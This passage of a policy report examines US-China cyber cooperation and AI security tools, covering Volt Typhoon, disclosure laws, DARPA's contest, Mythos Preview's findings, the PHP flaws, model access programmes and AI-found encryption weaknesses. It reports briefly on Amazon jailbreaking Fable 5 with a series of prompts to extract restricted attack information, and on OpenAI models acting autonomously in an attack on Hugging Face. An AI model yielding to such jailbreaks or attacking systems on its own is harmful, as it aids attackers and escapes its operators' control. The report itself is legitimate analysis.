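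Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. In April a Russian Security Council official, Oleg Khramov, said that the United States had left the talks and closed the channel. The Russian newspaper Kommersant later reported that the case had stalled without further American evidence, leaving charges over stolen payment-card data. In 2024 a Russian court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. Another court convicted four more in 2025 but released them because of time already spent in custody.

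Cooperation against a shared criminal enemy thus produced results within seven months, but every step depended on the wider relationship between the two governments. A prosecution that relies on foreign evidence, unlike a software patch, may fail once the governments involved stop speaking.

### Volt Typhoon

The United States and China each suspect the other of preparing to attack their infrastructure, which is a harder problem for them than crime. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group it called Volt Typhoon had been entering American networks since mid-2021. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

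Many of the targets had little value for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The group mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' machines, so a response team would have had few malicious files to share even if the two countries' teams had been on good terms.

China denies involvement. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published reports that linked the activity to ransomware criminals and accused American agencies of inventing the threat to win funding. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly connected the intrusions with American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a tacit admission and a warning. The remarks were reportedly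 ambiguous, and China has not confirmed the account.

The intruders are not known to have damaged any American power or water plant, so Beijing could argue that even a proven intrusion does not breach the UN norm on critical infrastructure. The United States may have made similar preparations. The New York Times reported in 2019 that it had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, but President Trump denied the report.

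Volt Typhoon is the strongest evidence in this record against sharing defences for critical infrastructure. A state that has spent years getting into a rival's water systems would lose that access if the rival learned to find intruders, so it has little reason to help. This objection is weaker for hospitals, banks and widely used software, where criminals threaten both countries and access may have less military value.

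### How vulnerability reports cross the border

Private researchers have long reported software flaws to companies in rival states without help from diplomats. A Chinese specialist who finds a flaw in American software usually tells the company that makes it.

Since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply network products in China to report vulnerabilities in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules encourage others who find vulnerabilities to report them too. They also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher may therefore warn an American software company about a flaw in its product, but not the American government's response team.

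The 48 hours matter because a repair usually takes longer. Under Anthropic's 135-day limit, for example, the Chinese state could know about a flaw for more than four months before the public did. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, found that the ministry shares its reports with China's national response team. It also traced links from that team to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency.

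#### Alibaba and Log4j

The best-known case began on 24 November 2021, when Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation. Apache, an American non-profit, maintains Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep records of their activity. Chen had found that an attacker could take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public about two weeks later, as Apache released a fix, and attackers around the world began looking for machines that lacked it.

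Chen's report helped to protect both American and Chinese servers. But in late December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats, because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. The ministry had learned of it from another organisation on 9 December. Alibaba said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

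The ministry objected to Alibaba's failure to inform it, not to Chen's having told the Americans, so the lesson for other Chinese companies was to tell both. Under that rule, companies can still report flaws abroad, but Chinese intelligence may also learn of each flaw early.

#### What changed afterwards

Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* argued that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and that the new rule had probably contributed. Google's later counts do not show a steady rise. It attributed seven exploited zero-days to Chinese state groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. These numbers are small, and they leave out exploits that nobody detected or could trace to a country. They are consistent with the rule having a modest effect or none, and they would not show whether China was saving a growing stock of zero-days for later.

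Suspicion later led Microsoft, for example, to limit what it tells Chinese security partners before a patch is ready. AI tools make the same problem more serious. If an American model found 500 flaws in a Chinese company's routers, the responsible course would be to tell the company, which would then have to tell the state within two days.

### American export rules

The United States also restricts exports of certain hacking tools, under a Commerce Department rule in force since March 2022. The rule covers equipment and software designed to create, direct or deliver programs that break into computers, along with the technology for developing them. A licence exception covers most countries but is much narrower for China. Private recipients there can use it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, but government users, including people acting on a government's behalf, cannot.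 Russian recipients cannot use it at all, because the sanctions of February 2022 require a licence for these items and do not allow this exception.

The rule allows ordinary bug reports. It exempts technology shared with those responsible for fixing a vulnerability so that they can fix it, and it does not cover published information. But it may restrict items sent with a report, such as a controlled tool for testing whether the flaw can be exploited. An American company could send that tool to a private Chinese security firm for incident response, but would normally need a licence to send it to a Chinese ministry.

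Microsoft objected that companies often cannot tell whether a foreign researcher is working for a government, and that this uncertainty would slow routine cooperation. The Commerce Department kept the restriction in May 2022, citing national security.

Under the American and Chinese rules, an American developer can lawfully tell a Chinese router company about a flaw, knowing that the Chinese government will hear of it within 48 hours. Yet the developer would have to ask the US government before giving the Chinese government's response team a controlled tool for checking the repair.

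## What tests show about AI as a defensive tool

Rival governments have a reason to negotiate over AI defences only if the tools make systems safer. Agreement is also easier if governments can share the benefits without sharing the model that produced them. The evidence on both points comes from a public contest, a developer's reports on its own model, government tests and one large incident in October 2026.

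### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis based on the systems' source code and discussions with the organisers and finalists, calls it the largest competition so far for such systems. The final took place eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

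In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. The seven finalists together found 54 of them (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent.

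Because the organisers had planted all 63 flaws, they could count the nine that no team found. A company that scans its own code can't tell how many flaws it missed. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident and survived years of use.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Twelve were in Java programs, for which the systems produced 11 patches. The other six were in programs written in C, the language of Linux and much other basic software, and the systems patched none of them, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems did about equally well on planted flaws in both languages, so the difference may be chance.

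DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a completed task could be either a patch or only a demonstration that a flaw was real. The finalists spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. A single user would probably pay less per flaw, since seven teams were working on the same flaws.

DARPA says all seven finalists have released their systems as open-source software, so defenders in China and Russia can download them too. The systems still need a language model to run. The finalists used credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but a Chinese user would probably have to connect a Chinese model, and the contest did not measure how well that would work. Only $82,000 of the finalists' spending went on language models, and the rest paid for other computing. Spending is a rough measure of what each part contributed, but it suggests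 that much of the method can be shared without the model.

DARPA then offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the offer ended in March 2026. A month later, a far more capable model was finding thousands of vulnerabilities.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners under Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme. On 22 May 2026 Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (those of high or critical severity) after one month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude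 Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for each stage between the model's first estimate and a finished repair.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real and also serious | 1,094 (62.4%) |
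| Reports sent to maintainers | 530 |
| Known patches | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, but the model often overstated how serious they were. If the unchecked findings are similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked because maintainers had asked to see findings directly.

Anthropic sells AI models and chose which results to publish. It also withholds most details until users have installed the patches, so outsiders cannot yet verify the partners' total. The open-source figures are more credible because six independent security firms did most of the checking. Mozilla's result allows a rough comparison with an older model, but the two versions of Firefox did not contain the same flaws.

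None of these figures measures how many attacks the repairs prevented. Anthropic gives one example of an avoided loss, in which the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account.

People can benefit from an AI model's security work without having access to the model. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge security certificates. With a forged certificate, a criminal could run a fake bank website that looked genuine to a customer's device. The maintainers have patched the flaw, and the patch protects any device whose owner installs it, in any country.

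### Why repair became the bottleneck

By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 14 per cent of the serious flaws it had reported to them. The company gave three reasons. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers had probably issued patches without announcing them. Anthropic also said its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system.

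Each finding takes a lot of human work. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers, often volunteers, then have to design a fix that does not break anything else. They were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's contest, where no maintainer was responsible for the result.

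Companies repair their own code faster because they do not have to persuade an outside volunteer to accept each change. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. Access to the most capable model therefore mattered less than having staff with the time and authority to make repairs.

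By June, many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A maintainer still has to review any patch a model writes.

The delay also lets known flaws accumulate before they are fixed. In May, Anthropic knew of 455 serious flaws that it had reported but could not confirm as patched, and another 827 that it had confirmed but not yet reported. A rival that obtained those 1,282 findings could use them in attacks until maintainers fixed the flaws. Exchanging findings faster than maintainers can fix them would therefore make both sides less safe.

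If repair is the bottleneck, the United States and China could help each other by paying engineers to review and test patches for open-source software that runs in both countries. This would not require them to exchange AI models or undisclosed software flaws.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, shows how slow repair can be and how fast attackers can move. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that let an attacker take over a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of them. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could trigger this deliberately and use the corrupted memory to run programs on the server.

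A PHP developer noticed signs of this problem in 2024, but nobody could show how to exploit it, and the possible repairs risked slowing PHP down or breaking existing programs. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and the need for consensus delayed the work for months. The security team is a small group of volunteers and paid developers. Daubois (2026), a member of the team, explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that someone on the team reads every report and tries to reproduce the flaw before reaching a verdict.

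*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts that Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security company Calif, began studying PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. This fits the expectation that people who search with similar models will find the same flaws. However, Calif was working within an OpenAI programme, so the two searches may have had more in common than the model. Austin credits his own knowledge of old PHP bugs as well as the model, and doubts that a generic prompt would have been enough.

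#### The race to patch

The maintainers planned to release the repair on 22 October, but the flaws' official identifiers began to circulate on 20 October. PHP moved the release forward by a day and told users to get ready, without revealing what the flaws were. In its announcement, quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), PHP reserved the right to release the repair even earlier if details leaked or attacks began.

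Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack. On the morning of 21 October, the software supplier Chainguard released repaired copies more than six hours too early, which gave attackers a chance to compare the old code with the new. PHP issued the official patches that afternoon, 71 days after the first report.

At least one attacker seems to have already known about the flaws. Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attacks, and on 17 October one of them recorded what looked like an attempt to use the flaws. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but attackers may still have learned of them before defenders had a patch.

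The warning was useful even without technical details. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) reports that government bodies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution. Rival governments could exchange a warning like this at little risk, since defenders would know when to act and attackers would get no help finding the flaw.

#### Why firewalls fell and websites held

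More than 22.6 million PHP installations were exposed to the internet and potentially at risk. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported on 30 October that attackers had not broken into any site running WordPress, the popular website software. The flaws were hard to exploit because modern servers change where code and data are stored in memory each time a program starts, and an attacker who doesn't know those locations will usually crash the program.

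Firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network, were easier targets. Every firewall on the same software version runs identical code, so attackers can study a copy in advance and work out how far apart its parts lie in memory. They then need only one memory address from the real device to calculate the rest. The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026) describes how one group did this for nine versions of the software on Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The group took full control of 24 firewalls and a management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

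The Israeli security company Dream linked the group to China and said it had used AI (Zorz, 2026, *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day*). The group combined the PHP flaws with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw public since May, to gain full control. Palo Alto Networks did not release its own updates for Fragnesia until November (Arghire, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*). Its firewalls also contained versions of PHP so old that the official October releases did not cover them.

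A public patch can fail to reach the machines that most need it. A website's operator can install a new version of PHP directly, but owners of firewalls, and of many hospital devices and industrial controllers, have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update. Manufacturers that sell in both countries could do a lot to fix this problem, which would remain if an arrangement helped only with open-source software.

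The October repair was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical problems, one of them left over from that repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

#### What reached rivals

Like any open-source patch, the PHP fix became available in rival states at the same time, so a Chinese university could protect its website as quickly as a Dutch ministry could. If Dream is right about the firewall attacks, the patch was also available in the country from which hackers were exploiting the flaws. The maintainers could not have withheld it from China without withholding it from everyone else.

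The PHP case shows what real attackers did, which no benchmark can. But it is one incident, and security companies can count only the break-ins they detect. It also cannot show whether AI helped defenders more than attackers, because nobody knows when someone would have found the flaws without AI.

### Biological defence

These results do not carry over easily to biology. A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, but a vaccine designed with AI still needs trials, factories and people to administer it, and a disease can spread in the meantime. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues present the dual use of biological AI tools as a trade-off but do not calculate whether the benefits or the dangers are larger. Researchers cannot answer that question with a contest like DARPA's, because they cannot release a dangerous pathogen to see how often the defences catch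 it. Countries can still share some of the benefits, such as a finished vaccine or an early warning of an outbreak, without sharing the AI model that designed the vaccine or detected the disease.

### How far Chinese models trail

In software, a country without access to the best American models may soon have comparable ones of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier American ones on 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. An attack on one of the networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

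On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it got as far as an American model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI warned against using its result to predict how soon open-weight models would match the much larger advance that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

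A joint British and American evaluation that month suggested that Chinese models had not yet matched it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) In one test, each model had to develop exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The other test used the 32-step network. The Decoder also reported GLM-5.2's result on full exploits.

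| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits giving full control, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's result was still a clear advance. CAISI had found an earlier Moonshot model, released in November 2025, only modestly better than the previous best Chinese model.

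Government tests allow a fairer comparison than developers' own scores because the evaluators can give every model the same task. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the evaluators did not penalize models for setting off alarms. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what those models can do without safeguards, not what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

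Both tests measured the ability to attack, which is the larger problem for a shared defensive arrangement. A model that cannot build a complete exploit may still be good at finding flaws or writing patches. There is some evidence of this from practice. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI models acting autonomously. Chinese defenders may therefore not be as far behind as the table suggests.

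In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If that is right, the United States would give up a lead of only months by letting Chinese defenders use such a model under supervision. An offer of access would lose its value to China just as quickly, so Washington could bargain with it only for a short time.

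## Who received restricted cyber models in 2026

A government can bargain with access to an AI model only if it controls that access. In April 2026 the US government did not control access to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic alone chose which defenders could use it. In June the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign user of two newer models, and by October American officials were helping to review applicants for the highest level of access.

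### How Project Glasswing worked

Project Glasswing began with twelve American organisations, including Anthropic. The others were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the equipment and chip makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, the only foreign user known in the first weeks was Britain's AI Security Institute.

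Members sent requests to the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but did not receive its parameters. They could use it on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure the devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks to find a system's weak points). Anthropic set aside $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

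The duty to share results was weak, since members would exchange information and good practice only "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any fixes it could disclose, and it published its first results in May. The announcement did not require anyone to warn foreign governments, or foreign users of the same software, before a patch was ready. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work, which would have meant that the company no longer chose the members.

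### The June expansion

The US government had some influence on membership before it issued any order. In the spring, Just Security noted reports that the administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries.

Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements before using the model. Anthropic had reason to be strict. Just Security reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of the company's vendors.

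Anthropic said it was "not disclosing the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly", according to the trade publication IDM. The Financial Times, citing an anonymous source, listed Canada, Australia, New Zealand, eight European countries, India, Japan and South Korea. China and Russia were not on the list. The new members reportedly included NATO, the European Union's cyber security agency ENISA, and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom.

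Swift, which carries payment messages between the world's banks, also joined. Chinese banks have no access to the model, but they use Swift, so its repairs can protect them.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI admitted far more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and later added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants prove their identity with a government document and describe the work they want to do. OpenAI therefore selects users mainly by identity and intent, whereas Anthropic chose Glasswing members by how many people depended on their software.

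OpenAI's contract allows only "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Customers may not share or sell their access without OpenAI's written consent, so an approved company would need that consent before letting a foreign partner use the tool. Customers also may not use it to help "any sanctioned entities", which would exclude the many Russian companies and some Chinese ones that are under American sanctions. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary.

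A separate tier serves government defenders and bans offensive operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* noted that OpenAI's plan referred to the "US and its allies". A rival government cannot check how another country's agencies use the model, so it might doubt that they follow the ban.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two closely related models. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later, the company received an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived.

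Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and said it had no other way to comply. It probably could not separate its users by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for clients, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls for doing so. Such controls would also make a future order easier to issue, because the government could shut out foreigners without cutting off American hospitals and banks.

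Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, described the order as the first export control on specific AI models. The government's letter did not give details of the danger. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, one White House adviser and anonymous officials.

#### A failed safeguard

The best-supported reason is that someone had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. According to reports that Nolan (2026) collected for Fortune in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

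Anthropic did not deny that the method worked, but thought it too minor to justify the order. By its account, the user essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already public and that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. If its description is accurate, though, the request that led to the shutdown was also the most ordinary defensive use of such a model, and a safeguard that blocked it would also block defenders.

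The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have discussed the jailbreak for hours before calling it a security threat.

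#### Suspected Chinese use

Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. This claim bears most directly on whether rivals could share access, but the evidence is thin. Semafor relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations, and that the company does not allow anyone in China to use its products.

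The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security.

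### ENISA and SK Telecom

Two organisations in countries friendly to the United States were refused access or lost it that month. The fullest account, *Anthropic走出危机？* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), is second-hand, drawing on Bloomberg and other reports.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. According to the article, the White House told Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access to Mythos a few days before Amazon's warning, and Anthropic did so the same day. The article presents this case, rather than Amazon's warning, as the trigger for the export order. It does not explain why the White House objected to SK Telecom.

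ENISA was invited to join Glasswing before the order, but learned in mid-June that it would not get access. Two weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the agency already had access. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and ENISA may have received an offer that it never had time to use.

About 200 organisations, including Cisco, kept using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. The order did not cover that older model. If ENISA was due to receive Mythos Preview like the other new members, someone must have made a separate decision to turn it away.

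The SK Telecom case is the more worrying one for a country that might rely on supervised access. The company is from an allied country and has a large stake in the supplier, yet it reportedly lost its access within a day and without a public reason. A Chinese bank could hardly expect better treatment, so it would have to keep other defences ready, which would make supervised access less valuable.

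### Partial easing and the new rules

On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report. The administration feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might misuse such models, but the first easing of restrictions also excluded allies. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their details with the authorities.

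Anthropic widened access again in August. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reported in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) that the company was offering the model's security abilities to more defenders, partly through security companies' products. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund to provide free usage to open-source developers.

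Since 6 October, defenders have applied for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Work it allows | Approved users | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, studying malicious programs, checking flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
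| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | No target |

Individuals can apply only for the Defense tier, which Anthropic considers enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. Former Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. The US government helps review every new applicant to that tier, so a foreign electric utility that wants the fullest access must satisfy both American officials and Anthropic.

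An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gave reasons why an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic would consider the laws the applicant was subject to and the risk that someone might divert the tools to other uses or force the applicant to hand over access. It would also be more cautious with organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. A later version omits this list, making it harder for applicants to know whether the same tests still apply.

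These criteria do not mention any country, but most Chinese companies would probably fail them. China's 48-hour rule for reporting software flaws to the government, for instance, resembles the legal pressure Anthropic was worried about. American companies are also subject to government orders, as Anthropic's experience in June showed, so Beijing could reasonably raise the same objection to relying on an American supplier.

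Organisations are not excluded simply for being foreign. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible. It has kept the names of its foreign members private, and it is unclear whether ENISA or SK Telecom ever got access.

The programme also allows an approved security company to use the model on a customer's behalf without giving the customer access to it. The company's staff run the model on the customer's code and hand over only a finished product, such as a report or repaired software. This reveals less about the model than supervised use does, but the customer still has to show its code to an outsider. Anthropic must approve each such service separately.

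### The secret weaknesses in encryption

By December 2026, access to a model's findings had become an issue as well as access to the model itself. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

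In *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that the private talks with the NSA and CAISI began in the summer. Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results and break encryption itself. According to the same report, the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

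On 2 December, the NSA, the American cyber security agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies named no company, discovery or algorithm (Robinson 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA wrote separately of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The two statements are compatible if the danger is mainly to information that must stay secret for years, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption.

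Although the flaw was not public, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American government systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also resist quantum computers. Eight large technology companies gave everyone else similar advice. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet". Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had originally intended.

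Even this advice may have revealed a weakness in common encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had never approved for such systems. Websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use some of them widely. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken them. But Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's encryption code, concluded from the guidance that a common type of encryption, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. No agency has confirmed this. Chinese and Russian specialists can read the same guidance and look for weaknesses in the same methods.

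Anthropic was much more open about another discovery that week. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, after showing it to the government and outside experts. Nobody can use the attack against today's systems, which is probably why Anthropic could publish it.

#### Which governments knew

The British government is the only foreign government known to have received private notice of the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the centre heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Whitehouse as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Asked who had made the discovery and why the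 details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA.

It is not publicly known whether the United States told China or Russia anything in private. Even without an agreement, both countries could read the December warning and can adopt the new encryption methods, which are published standards. But they did not receive the finding, which would have helped them decide which systems to replace first.

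By sharing the finding, the United States could give up an unusually long-lasting source of intelligence. Replacing encryption across a country takes years, whereas a software company can repair its product in weeks. Until a rival has finished, an intelligence agency that knows the weakness may be able to read some of the rival's messages, including old ones it has already recorded. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", so China may find the same weaknesses before the United States has finished replacing its own systems.

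## What happens when a major power is left out

Governments usually withhold a technology from a rival to slow the rival down. If China cannot use the best American model, its agencies and hackers may go some months without an equal tool, and American and allied defenders can use that time to repair their systems. But the rival may build its own version, which the excluding government cannot monitor or switch off. If it does not, its hospitals and banks stay easier to attack, and some of the damage may spill over to its trading partners, as it did in 2017.

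Other countries that fear the same treatment may look for a second supplier, and in time rival blocs could form, with separate models, software and response teams. The gravest possible effect is fear of a first strike. A state that expects its rival to become able to disable its networks has some reason to attack first. Repairs can add to the pressure, because an intelligence service that has been saving software flaws may have to use them before they are fixed once a rival's model starts finding them. There is no public evidence that a government has attacked for either reason.

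The effect of excluding a major power depends largely on whether it would have built its own version anyway. If so, exclusion neither caused nor prevented the effort. Earlier exclusions in space, satellite navigation and computer security give some idea of how often this is the case.

### China's space station

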